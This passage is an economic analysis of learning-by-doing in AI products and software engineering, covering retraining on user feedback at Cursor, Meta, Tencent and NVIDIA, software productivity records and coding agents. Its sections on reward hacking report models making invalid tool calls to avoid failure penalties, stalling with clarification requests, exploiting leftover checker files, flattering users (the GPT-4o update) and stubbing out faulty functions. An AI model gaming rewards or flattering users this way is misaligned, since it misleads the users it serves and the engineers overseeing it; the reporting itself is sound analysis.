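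Klein and colleagues support data sharing because they think stronger competition requires it, though it probably won't be enough on its own. Allcott and colleagues expect it to change very little. Hagiu and Wright add that data sharing can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to attract its own users with low prices.

More data clearly still helps with rare searches, so the case for a lasting advantage is strongest there. There is a much weaker case that the advantage reinforces itself, with better results attracting more users and so more data. That would also require users to switch over modest differences in quality, and Allcott and colleagues found little sign that they do.

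Research can also make user data less valuable. Speech recognition programs such as Dragon once had to learn each customer's voice, and became more accurate the longer that person used them. Developers then used existing databases of speech to train systems that could recognize a new speaker's words with little or no training on that person's voice. Many companies now offer such systems, and Hagiu and Wright expect the same to happen in other fields.

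## Coding assistants and chatbots retrained on their users

Some AI companies retrain their models on records of how customers use them, which is the closest AI comes to learning by producing. Cursor, Tencent, NVIDIA and Meta have all reported that this improved their products. None of them has published a curve of quality against cumulative use, so their results don't give a learning rate. Retraining on these records can also teach a model to behave badly, for example by flattering people, a problem that rarely arises in factories.

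### How the loop works

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the editor now goes by the name Grok Build, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). One of its models, Composer, is a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor retrains it:

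1. The editor logs how users respond to the model's work, for example whether they keep an edit or send a complaint.
2. Software turns these responses into a reward, a number that is higher when the user seems satisfied.
3. A training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely.
4. Engineers run the new version on a set of coding tests to check that it hasn't got worse.
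5. Cursor sends the new version to users, whose responses provide the data for the next round.

Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions and takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of training, called online reinforcement learning, works best on data from the current version of the model. In older data, users were reacting to choices that the updated model might no longer make.

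As in a chip factory, the data is a by-product of production, but learning from it takes paid work. That work is becoming easier to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the retraining loop, so a newcomer can get the method for free but still needs users to supply the data.

### Learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Tab runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified example from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected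 reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and both versions handled similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. They would reject about 49 instead of 70, so they would get about the same help with fewer interruptions.

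ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* points out that a model can raise its acceptance rate just by withholding its least promising suggestions. But even if users would have rejected all of the missing 21%, withholding them would have raised the rate by only 27%. No real filter is that accurate, so the remaining suggestions probably also got better, or at least easier to accept. The company that sells the product reported these figures without explaining how it trained the earlier model or ran the comparison.

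### Comparing two versions at the same time

Cursor tested its retraining of Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions over the same period (an A/B test). Edits by the retrained model stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

An A/B test runs the old and new versions of a coding assistant or chatbot at the same time, so a general time trend can't explain the difference between them. Most studies of factories had trouble separating learning from such trends, because a company like Boeing could not build the same bomber in the same month with and without its accumulated experience. However, an A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that changed in the new version, including any improvements that engineers made without using data from users.

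Meta has published the longest series of such tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each for a week against the version then in use. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much those users engaged with them, by up to 19.4%.

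Some of these gains had little to do with learning from users. Meta added image generation in the ninth version, which raised regular use by 1.7%, and extended it in the tenth. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't explain all the growth in engagement since launch.

Meta also made much of its progress before it had public users. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 7.5% in the seventh, the last before launch, and to 5.8% in the eighth. Most of that improvement therefore came from paid annotators and internal testers, whose work a manufacturer would count as product development.

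### Getting more from the same data

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, is a clearer case of engineers improving a product by using its data better. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBuddy's autocomplete model on the code that developers eventually wrote. When the model receives a request, their system records the code immediately before and after the cursor. Once the developer has finished working between those two points, the system treats the code there as the right answer. A second language model trims this code to the part that would have made a useful suggestion, and a further check removes unreliable examples. The autocomplete model then learns to reproduce the remaining code, without needing a reward.

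Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code written by the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model was making fewer or shorter suggestions. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the improvement extended to people whose work hadn't supplied the data.

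Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training, and they attribute the steady 10-point rise over five months to better ways of extracting, rewriting, checking and mixing the data. An analyst who plotted acceptance against cumulative requests would get a rising curve that looked like the result of experience, even though the amount of training data had stayed the same.

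The dataset was also tiny compared with usage. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, averaging 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The 50,000 examples equal about 2% of one day's requests. The main result therefore only weakly supports Dong and colleagues' argument that a data flywheel will protect the leading product. A rival with 200 users could log 50,000 requests in a day, although it would need longer to collect that many good examples.

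NVIDIA's internal assistant, which answers employees' questions about subjects such as holidays and company policy, learned from even less data. In three months, its users gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues used these ratings to improve two parts of the system (*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, 2025).

The first was the router, a model that decides which specialised part of the assistant should answer a question. For example, it had mistakenly sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. Shukla and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on part of a set of 685 examples, most of which came from the feedback. The new model matched the 96% accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced and took 0.08 seconds per question instead of 0.26. This is one of the few published cases in which user feedback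 made the same quality cheaper to provide, as experience does in a factory. But tuning only the small model's prompt had already brought it to 86%, so training on the examples added 10 points.

The other part rewrites questions before the assistant searches for documents. Shukla and colleagues found only four suitable examples of its mistakes, so they had a large model generate 5,000 artificial ones. After training on most of these, a smaller model scored 77.5%, compared with the old model's 73.8%. They set aside a tenth of the examples for testing, so the difference is about 18 questions out of 500 and could partly be chance. The test questions were also artificial, so the score may not show how well the model handles real ones.

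### Why there is no learning rate yet

Calculating a learning rate requires measuring quality at two or more levels of cumulative experience. Three of the companies have published something close to a learning curve, but each left out an essential part.

| Product | Measure of quality | Plotted against | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | A score from training | Successive versions | The number of interactions behind each version |
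| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Similarity to the code developers wrote | 30,000 to 200,000 training examples | The effect on acceptance by users |
| Meta's AI characters | Cumulative growth in engagement | Successive releases | The effect of model updates alone |

CodeBuddy's curve comes closest. In a separate experiment limited to Python, Dong and colleagues found that the model's score generally rose as they added examples, with some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. They saw no sign of levelling off. But the amount of data doubled fewer than three times, and 200,000 examples are less than a tenth of a day's requests, so the curve can't show what a company gains from its second year of data.

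The learning rate implied by Cursor's results depends on how much the training data grew, and that figure is missing. If retraining Composer 1.5 caused the whole 3.13% fall in dissatisfied messages, a doubling of its training data over that period would imply a learning rate of about 3%, while a tenfold increase would imply about 1%.

Frequent updates don't imply fast learning in Wright's sense either. A company that retrains its model every five hours completes about 1,750 rounds in a year. If traffic is steady, one more round then adds less than 0.06% to the cumulative data, and doubling the total takes another year. An experience curve would therefore predict ever smaller gains from each update unless traffic grows quickly.

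As with search engines, cumulative use may be the wrong measure, because old data can lose its value. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on recent conversations and another on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the first copy. The researchers also trained models to predict which of two responses an annotator would prefer. One was right 72.5% of the time on data collected up to September 2024, but 57.2% of the time on the next batch, from October. Random guessing would be right half the time.

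A company could measure the learning rate directly by training copies of one model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its recent user interactions, then testing each copy on randomly chosen users. This would resemble the Cliqz experiment on search results. Companies such as Cursor and Meta already have what they need to run this experiment, but they have a commercial reason to keep the results secret, since rivals could learn from them how much data they need to catch up.

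### Models that gamed the reward

Online reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earns a high reward more common, whether or not it helps the user. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer.

In one case, Cursor discarded every example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. This encouraged invalid calls on tasks the model was likely to fail, because they avoided the penalty for failure. For example, if success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

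In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify the request instead of making a risky edit. Some requests do need clarification, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

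Tab's reward works in much the same way, since showing nothing earns zero and a rejected suggestion earns less. Cursor wants Tab to avoid that risk, because the programmer can carry on typing, but an agent that avoids a task has failed. A reward that improves one product can therefore make another worse, and engineers may find out only after the model has reached customers.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats on an artificial test gets a higher score, but people who need working code will notice that something is wrong. Engineers can then use each attempt to find and fix a fault in the reward. This argument is convincing when the failure is easy to see, as with missing edits, but less so when users like behaviour that the company should be discouraging.

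### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and the company believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

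The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. A learning curve based on user ratings would have shown the update as an improvement.

Meta's twelfth version failed in a different way. Its developers trained the chat model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. On a reward model trained on user conversations, the twelfth version outscored the previous one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. On another, trained on internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model instead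 of becoming more engaging, so Meta now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

Meta also decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model thanks them or wishes them good night, and seldom when it asks a useful question. Training on these ratings would favour pleasantries and long answers.

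### Why production rarely misleads a factory

Experience in a factory mostly teaches people how to make a fixed product with less work. With a frozen design like the B-17's, managers can count the hours to see whether a change in working methods saves labour. A chip maker can test whether each memory chip works. The factory can check each product against a specification that doesn't depend on what its workers have learned.

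A model trained on user reactions has no such specification. The reactions determine what it learns and often whether the company considers the new version better. If people reward flattery, the model flatters them more and its ratings improve. This training changes the product itself, so a wrong lesson can reach every customer within hours.

Factory workers also understand what the product is for. A riveter knows that leaving out rivets would save time but make the aircraft unsafe. Training a model on a reward doesn't provide that knowledge, and the broken tool calls show that it can reinforce a shortcut any competent programmer would recognize as bad work.

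The difference between factories and AI companies is one of degree. A factory that pays only for quantity may get careless work, which is one reason to employ inspectors. AI companies also need to inspect their models, and inspection works best when it uses evidence other than the signal that trained the model. Code offers more of this evidence than conversation does, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

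### Noisy and missing feedback

Users' reactions are also a poor measure of quality even when nothing is gaming them. A programmer may reject a correct suggestion after changing plans, or accept a bad one and fix it later. Jackson and colleagues say that training Composer on user responses takes large batches of data to show any progress. Dong and colleagues worry that the code that developers finally keep may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to copy.

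Most users give no explicit feedback. NVIDIA's assistant was open to more than 30,000 employees and handled about 2,000 different questions a week, or roughly 26,000 in three months, but received only 1,224 ratings. Few of the complaints were useful for training. Shukla and colleagues traced more than 90% of the thumbs-down ratings to something other than the two faults they set out to fix. An AI judge flagged 140 possible routing errors, but only 32 were real.

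Privacy rules remove more of the data. NVIDIA's policies restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, even though the users were its own employees. Customers who buy a coding assistant have stronger reasons to protect their code. Cursor's team plan includes a team-wide privacy mode, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*. If a mode like this keeps a customer's code out of training, the company earns revenue from that customer's use without gaining experience from it.

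Withheld data, like incomplete counts of research, distorts an experience curve only if the share withheld changes. For example, if a product spreads first among hobbyists and later among large companies that withhold their data, total use will grow faster than the data available for training. The training data will also underrepresent the large private codebases where business customers most need help.

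The amount of feedback per task is also changing. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but agents increasingly work alone for several hours. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect fewer responses, though each should be more informative because the user will be judging finished work. Interactions in 2024 and 2026 may therefore not be equivalent units of experience.

### Synthetic tasks in place of users

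Even Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated tasks. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. To create one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program with a large set of tests. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and it earns a reward if the program passes the tests again.

These tasks need computing power and existing code, but no customers. They also provide a clear measure of success, which user reactions rarely do. But reward hacking still occurs. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file from a code-checking program and used it to work out part of the deleted feature. In another, it recovered the design of a missing software component by decompiling a finished program.

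User data is still valuable for teaching what is hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues explain that they can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes direction and gets annoyed. Real interactions can also help adapt a model to one organisation's habits. This suggests that models will learn most of their technical skill from synthetic tasks and learn how to work with people from their users.

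That division makes it harder to attribute a product's improvement to its use. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained and published. Cursor then added synthetic tasks, new training methods and what it had learned from users. If cumulative use grew between the two versions, the effects of all these changes would look like gains from use in a plot of quality against use.

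SpaceX's AI division had already trained a model with Cursor before SpaceX bought the company, as Moon reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). While working on Composer 2.5, the two were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total computation, using both companies' data and techniques. If that model is much better, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's users and how much from SpaceX's chips.

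## Software engineering and its weak record of productivity growth

Software engineers write the programs that train AI models and serve them to customers, so an experience curve in software work would lower the cost of AI. There is little evidence of such a curve. In a set of 602 Finnish projects, output per hour rose by about a third over roughly a decade, and a larger international database shows no steady improvement. Individual programmers and teams do get faster with practice, but much of what they learn applies to only one system or one set of colleagues. AI coding agents have recently cut the labour in some projects by far more than practice did, but most of that gain comes from having a new tool.

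### Why a program is not like an aircraft

A software company writes a program once and then copies it for almost nothing, whereas an aircraft maker has to build every plane it sells. The cost of another copy therefore doesn't measure what the programmers have learned. The closest equivalent to one of Wright's aircraft is a whole software project, but a company has no reason to pay for the same project twice.

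Programmers also remove repetition inside a program. Brooks (1986) points out in *No Silver Bullet* that when two parts are alike, programmers merge them into a subroutine, a piece of code that the rest of the program can use. A car factory gets better at fitting a bolt by doing it thousands of times, but a programmer who has solved a problem once can reuse the solution and spend the next hour on something less familiar.

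Brooks divides the difficulty of programming into two parts. Essential work is deciding precisely what the program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental work is everything else, such as expressing the design in a programming language or waiting for a slow computer. If accidental work takes up a share a of all effort, eliminating it completely multiplies productivity by

1/(1 − a)

If a is one half, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires a to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that high. He therefore predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

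The big gains before 1986 fit this account. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with raising productivity at least fivefold. But a company can make that switch only once, and later languages had less accidental work left to remove. The price-performance of computer hardware, by contrast, had improved a millionfold over 30 years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Brooks thought hardware was the exception among technologies and software's slow progress was normal.

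Brooks's argument depends on how much of the work is accidental, and he had no measurements of that. QSM's *Software Estimation Best Practices*, from a company that sells tools for planning software projects, cites an estimate that coding and unit testing make up 30% of the effort on a medium or large project. Doubling the speed of that work would save 15% of the total effort, and even doing it instantly would raise productivity by a factor of only 1.4. However, Brooks expected many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain eventually.

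### What project records show

The Finnish projects come from a commercial database to which companies submit their own figures. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues used it in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* to study work by 32 companies between 1978 and 2003. They measured output in function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as accepting inputs, producing reports and maintaining files, and weight each item by complexity.

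Projects from 1978 to 1994 averaged 0.177 function points per hour, and those from 1997 to 2003 averaged 0.233, which the researchers round to a 33% improvement. Most of the early projects date from the late 1980s onwards, so the two groups are roughly ten years apart and productivity grew by a little under 3% a year.

The two groups also contained different kinds of projects. Premraj and colleagues therefore estimated effort per function point for each starting year, controlling for business sector and for whether the project was new development or maintenance. Productivity improved until the early 1990s, got worse until about 1997, and then improved again more slowly. Very few projects dated from before the late 1980s, so the early part of this trend is uncertain.

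Differences between companies accounted for 26% of the variation in productivity, and the year accounted for 8%. Banks roughly doubled their output per hour between the two periods, from 0.116 to 0.237 function points, while manufacturers stayed at about 0.34. The organisation that runs the database suggested that banks were benefiting from heavy investment in the structure of their systems during the 1990s. If so, the largest gain in the data came from deliberate spending, as with process research in the chemical industry.

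Larger databases show no steady growth in productivity. Jiang, Naudé and Comstock (2007), in *The Variation of Software Development Productivity 1995-2005*, analysed 4,106 projects from ISBSG, an international benchmarking group, and found that productivity rose and fell irregularly. TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) describes a QSM analysis in which productivity declined over the long run. The typical project took about two years in the early 1980s and ten to eleven months from 1995 onwards, but projects also got smaller. Planning and release take time even for a small project, so smaller projects may explain some of the apparent decline.

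A slow yearly gain doesn't necessarily mean a low learning rate. The Finnish figures imply that effort per function point fell by 24% in about ten years. If the cumulative output of software grew by 10% a year, the learning rate would be 18%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft. If it grew by 20% a year, the learning rate would be 10%. These rates are only illustrations, because nobody has counted all the function points ever written. A time trend would fit equally well.

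The Finnish data are more useful on economies of scale. For new development, effort rose almost exactly in proportion to project size. For maintenance, doubling the size raised effort by only about 66%, so each function point took about 17% less work. Bigger projects therefore can't explain much of the improvement, especially since average project size was falling.

### Why output is hard to measure

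Lines of code are easy to count but a poor measure of output. The count depends on the language and on how programmers lay out the text, and much of the work on a project produces no code. If a programmer replaces 10,000 lines with 1,000 lines that call a free library, the program does the same job and is easier to maintain, but output measured in lines falls by 90 percent.

Function points avoid that problem because they count what the program does. They still require judgement about complexity, and the counting rules have changed. The Finnish database used three versions of the rules between 1978 and 1995, and its operators had to recount all the older projects to make them comparable. Kitchenham and Mendes raise a more basic objection in *Software Productivity Measurement Using Multiple Size Measures*, which is that dividing size by effort assumes a single number can describe a program's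 size. They propose a measure that combines several aspects of size, each weighted by how well it predicts effort.

Neither lines of code nor function points fully reflect quality. If two payroll systems of 500 function points, one from 1990 and one from 2000, each took 2,500 hours to write, measured productivity would be the same for both, even if the later one crashed a tenth as often and resisted attacks that would have broken the earlier one. Software has become more secure, more connected and easier to use in many ways since the 1980s, so real productivity has probably grown faster than measured productivity, though no one knows how much faster.

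Missing records add to the uncertainty. Liebchen and Shepperd (2005), in *Software productivity analysis of a large data set*, had access to more than 25,000 completed projects at one multinational company but could use only 1,413, because the data for the rest were incomplete. Projects with complete records may have better managers than average, which would make them a poor guide to the industry.

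### Experience in Boehm's cost model

Managers have long assumed that experienced programmers need less time. Barry Boehm put numbers on this in 1981 with COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which he calibrated on 63 projects. It estimates effort as

effort = a·(size)^b·m1·m2·…·m15

where size is in thousands of lines of code, a and b depend on the type of project, and the 15 multipliers adjust for conditions such as the reliability the customer needs. Three of the multipliers describe the team's experience. The table converts Boehm's values into the fall in effort for each doubling of the time that the team has spent on that kind of work.

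| Experience with | Range | Fall in effort over the range | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of application | 1 to 12 years | 27% | 9% |
| The computer and its operating system | 4 months to 3 years | 18% | 6% |
| The programming language | 4 months to 3 years | 11% | 4% |

These rates are all well below the 20% typical of aircraft and memory chips, although a team that gains all three kinds of experience at once would improve faster than the rate in any single row. Ability matters more than experience in the model, where moving from the lowest to the highest rating for programmers' capability halves the effort, whatever their experience.

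Boehm's multipliers measure experience in years per person, which hardly accumulates across an industry. If the number of programmers doubles every five years and nobody leaves, half of them always have less than five years' experience, however much code the industry has written. Individual practice could therefore make every programmer faster over a career without raising average productivity from one decade to the next. For average productivity to rise, experienced programmers have to pass on what they know through tools, shared code or training.

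### Learning by individuals and teams

Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007) asked what kind of experience makes programmers more productive in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*. They studied more than 14 years of records from a telecommunications company, starting when the company began work on a major product. Their unit of analysis was the modification request, a single requested change to the software, which is about the closest thing in software development to a repeated task.

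Research on software development has found learning curves. Developers working alone benefited most from earlier work on the same system. Groups and larger units benefited more from experience with a variety of related systems, probably because their changes affected several parts of the product at once. Experience with unrelated systems helped individuals, groups and larger units least. A company that starts a completely new product can therefore expect to lose much of the benefit of what its programmers have learned, as memory chip makers sometimes did when they moved to a new generation of chips.

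In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) separated individual experience from experience working together at an Indian software services company that formed new teams for its projects. They measured familiarity by how often, on average, each pair of team members had worked together before. Teams with more familiarity performed better. Members' years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance, but their years in a role, such as project manager, did. In a 2013 article on the company's projects, Huckman and Staats reported that a 50% increase in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget.

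Managers may keep successful teams together, so some of the apparent benefit of familiarity could come from choosing good teams, as with the suppliers of wartime aircraft. But familiarity plausibly helps too, because people who have worked together know who understands which part of the system and whose estimates to trust.

This kind of experience disappears when a team breaks up. A company could complete hundreds of projects and still have teams whose members have never worked together, so its cumulative output is a poor measure of what its current teams know. The learning that Boh et al. and Huckman et al. found is therefore compatible with the weak trend in the industry's records.

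### Slow compilers and fast solvers

Researchers can measure progress in some kinds of software by how fast it runs instead of how long it took to write. In 1998 Todd Proebsting made a deliberately rough estimate for compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. He assumed that the optional steps compilers use to speed up the translated code made typical programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on such steps for about 36 years. By this estimate, compiler research had doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

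Kevin Scott checked the estimate in 2001 by running standard test programs with and without these steps, and found it broadly right. The comparison leaves out the main benefit of compilers, which is letting people program in high-level languages at all. Proebsting similarly suggested that researchers might achieve more by making programmers more productive than by making programs faster.

Solvers for linear programming have a much better record. A linear program is a problem such as planning an airline's schedule at the lowest cost, where the costs and limits are linear functions of the quantities to be chosen. Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solver CPLEX, reported in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002) that algorithms and computers had each become roughly a thousand times as fast since 1987. Together, these gains meant that a problem that would once have taken a year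 took about 30 seconds. Over those 14 or so years, better algorithms alone doubled the speed every 17 months.

That pace did not last. Koch and others (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found that algorithms for linear programming had become about nine times as fast, a doubling roughly every six years. Algorithms for the harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers had become about 50 times as fast. These figures understate the progress because the old solvers couldn't solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

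A compiler has to keep the programmer's method, so it can only carry out the same steps more efficiently. Solver developers can replace the method, and a better method's advantage may grow with the size of the problem, much like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. They can also measure success clearly by testing every change on a library of real problems, as Stockfish's developers do with test games. Customers add to that library when they send in problems that the solver handles badly. Developers can therefore learn from use, but the improvements come from research, and neither Bixby nor Koch and others compared the improvements with the number of problems customers had solved.

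### What coding agents have changed

In a METR trial from the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools (METR, 2026). The results of METR's next trial, which began that August, were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on some tasks. Those developers are likely to be the ones who benefit most from AI, so the trial probably understated the gain. According to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but had only very weak evidence of how much.

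Individual projects have shown much larger savings. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That is around 700 working days, which implies that the agents reduced human labour by a factor of about 60.

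Total cost fell much less than labour hours, so labour hours overstate the gain, as they did in the Liberty shipyards. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the port cost about $175,000 including 11 days of Sumner's time, and three engineers working for a year would have cost $600,000, or 3.4 times as much.

The port was also unusually well suited to agents. The old program defined what the new one should do, so most of the remaining work was what Brooks called accidental. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and worked with either language. They showed the agents what was still broken, and Sumner merged the new version only after it passed all of them on every platform. Users or developers still found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, which the team has since fixed. A company that wants a new product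 has no finished design to copy and no existing tests for it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work, measuring how the company's own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The results depend heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

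The old measurement problems apply to agents too. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commentary on OpenAI's data, notes that lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher stayed nearly level. Productivity at OpenAI would therefore have risen about eightfold if measured by lines of code, but very little if measured by experiments. Some researchers also complained about low-quality AI work, which neither count would reveal.

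Brooks wrote in 1986 that he did not expect artificial intelligence to bring a tenfold gain in software productivity. The programs he had in mind followed rules taken from human experts and had little in common with today's agents. A 60-fold cut in the labour for one port is compatible with his argument, since nearly all of that project was accidental work in his sense. Design is the harder test. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people with them, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents have therefore begun to do some of the essential work too.

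### A new tool or more experience

A recent experiment shows how much of a productivity gain can come from the tool alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR assigned the models at random, so greater experience among the Fable 5 users is an unlikely explanation. This was a pilot on a single task, though, and the speedup may be quite different for other work.

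A better coding agent is an outside improvement for the company that buys it, like a better machine tool. It lowers costs from the first day, no matter how much code the company has written before. Some of the agent's skill may come from experience, since companies such as Cursor retrain their models on users' responses. But that experience belongs to the company that trains the model, and any customer can buy the result.

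Practice still affects how much people benefit from the tool. OpenAI's success rate rose partly because its models improved, but the mix of delegated tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned which tasks an agent can handle. If staff stopped delegating the hardest tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The staff would have learned by doing, but the higher rate would overstate the agents' progress.

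Sumner's port also involved the kind of learning that happens in a factory. It required translating 1,448 similar files, far more repetition than software projects usually contain. Sumner tried the process on three files first. When the agents began interfering with each other's work, Sumner changed their instructions. When they started replacing faulty functions with empty ones, a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped it within hours. Sumner describes this as fixing the process that generates the code instead of fixing the code by hand, as an engineer on an assembly line would. Sumner didn't publish the hours and computing used for each successive file, which might have formed a learning curve.

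The size of the gains still suggests that better tools matter more than practice. Under Boehm's multipliers, having 12 years of experience with an application instead of one cuts effort by 27%. METR's participants saved 45% of their time by switching models. A company could measure the effect of practice by keeping one model unchanged for a year and recording how long its engineers take on comparable tasks. Few companies are likely to do this while switching to each new model saves more time than practice does.
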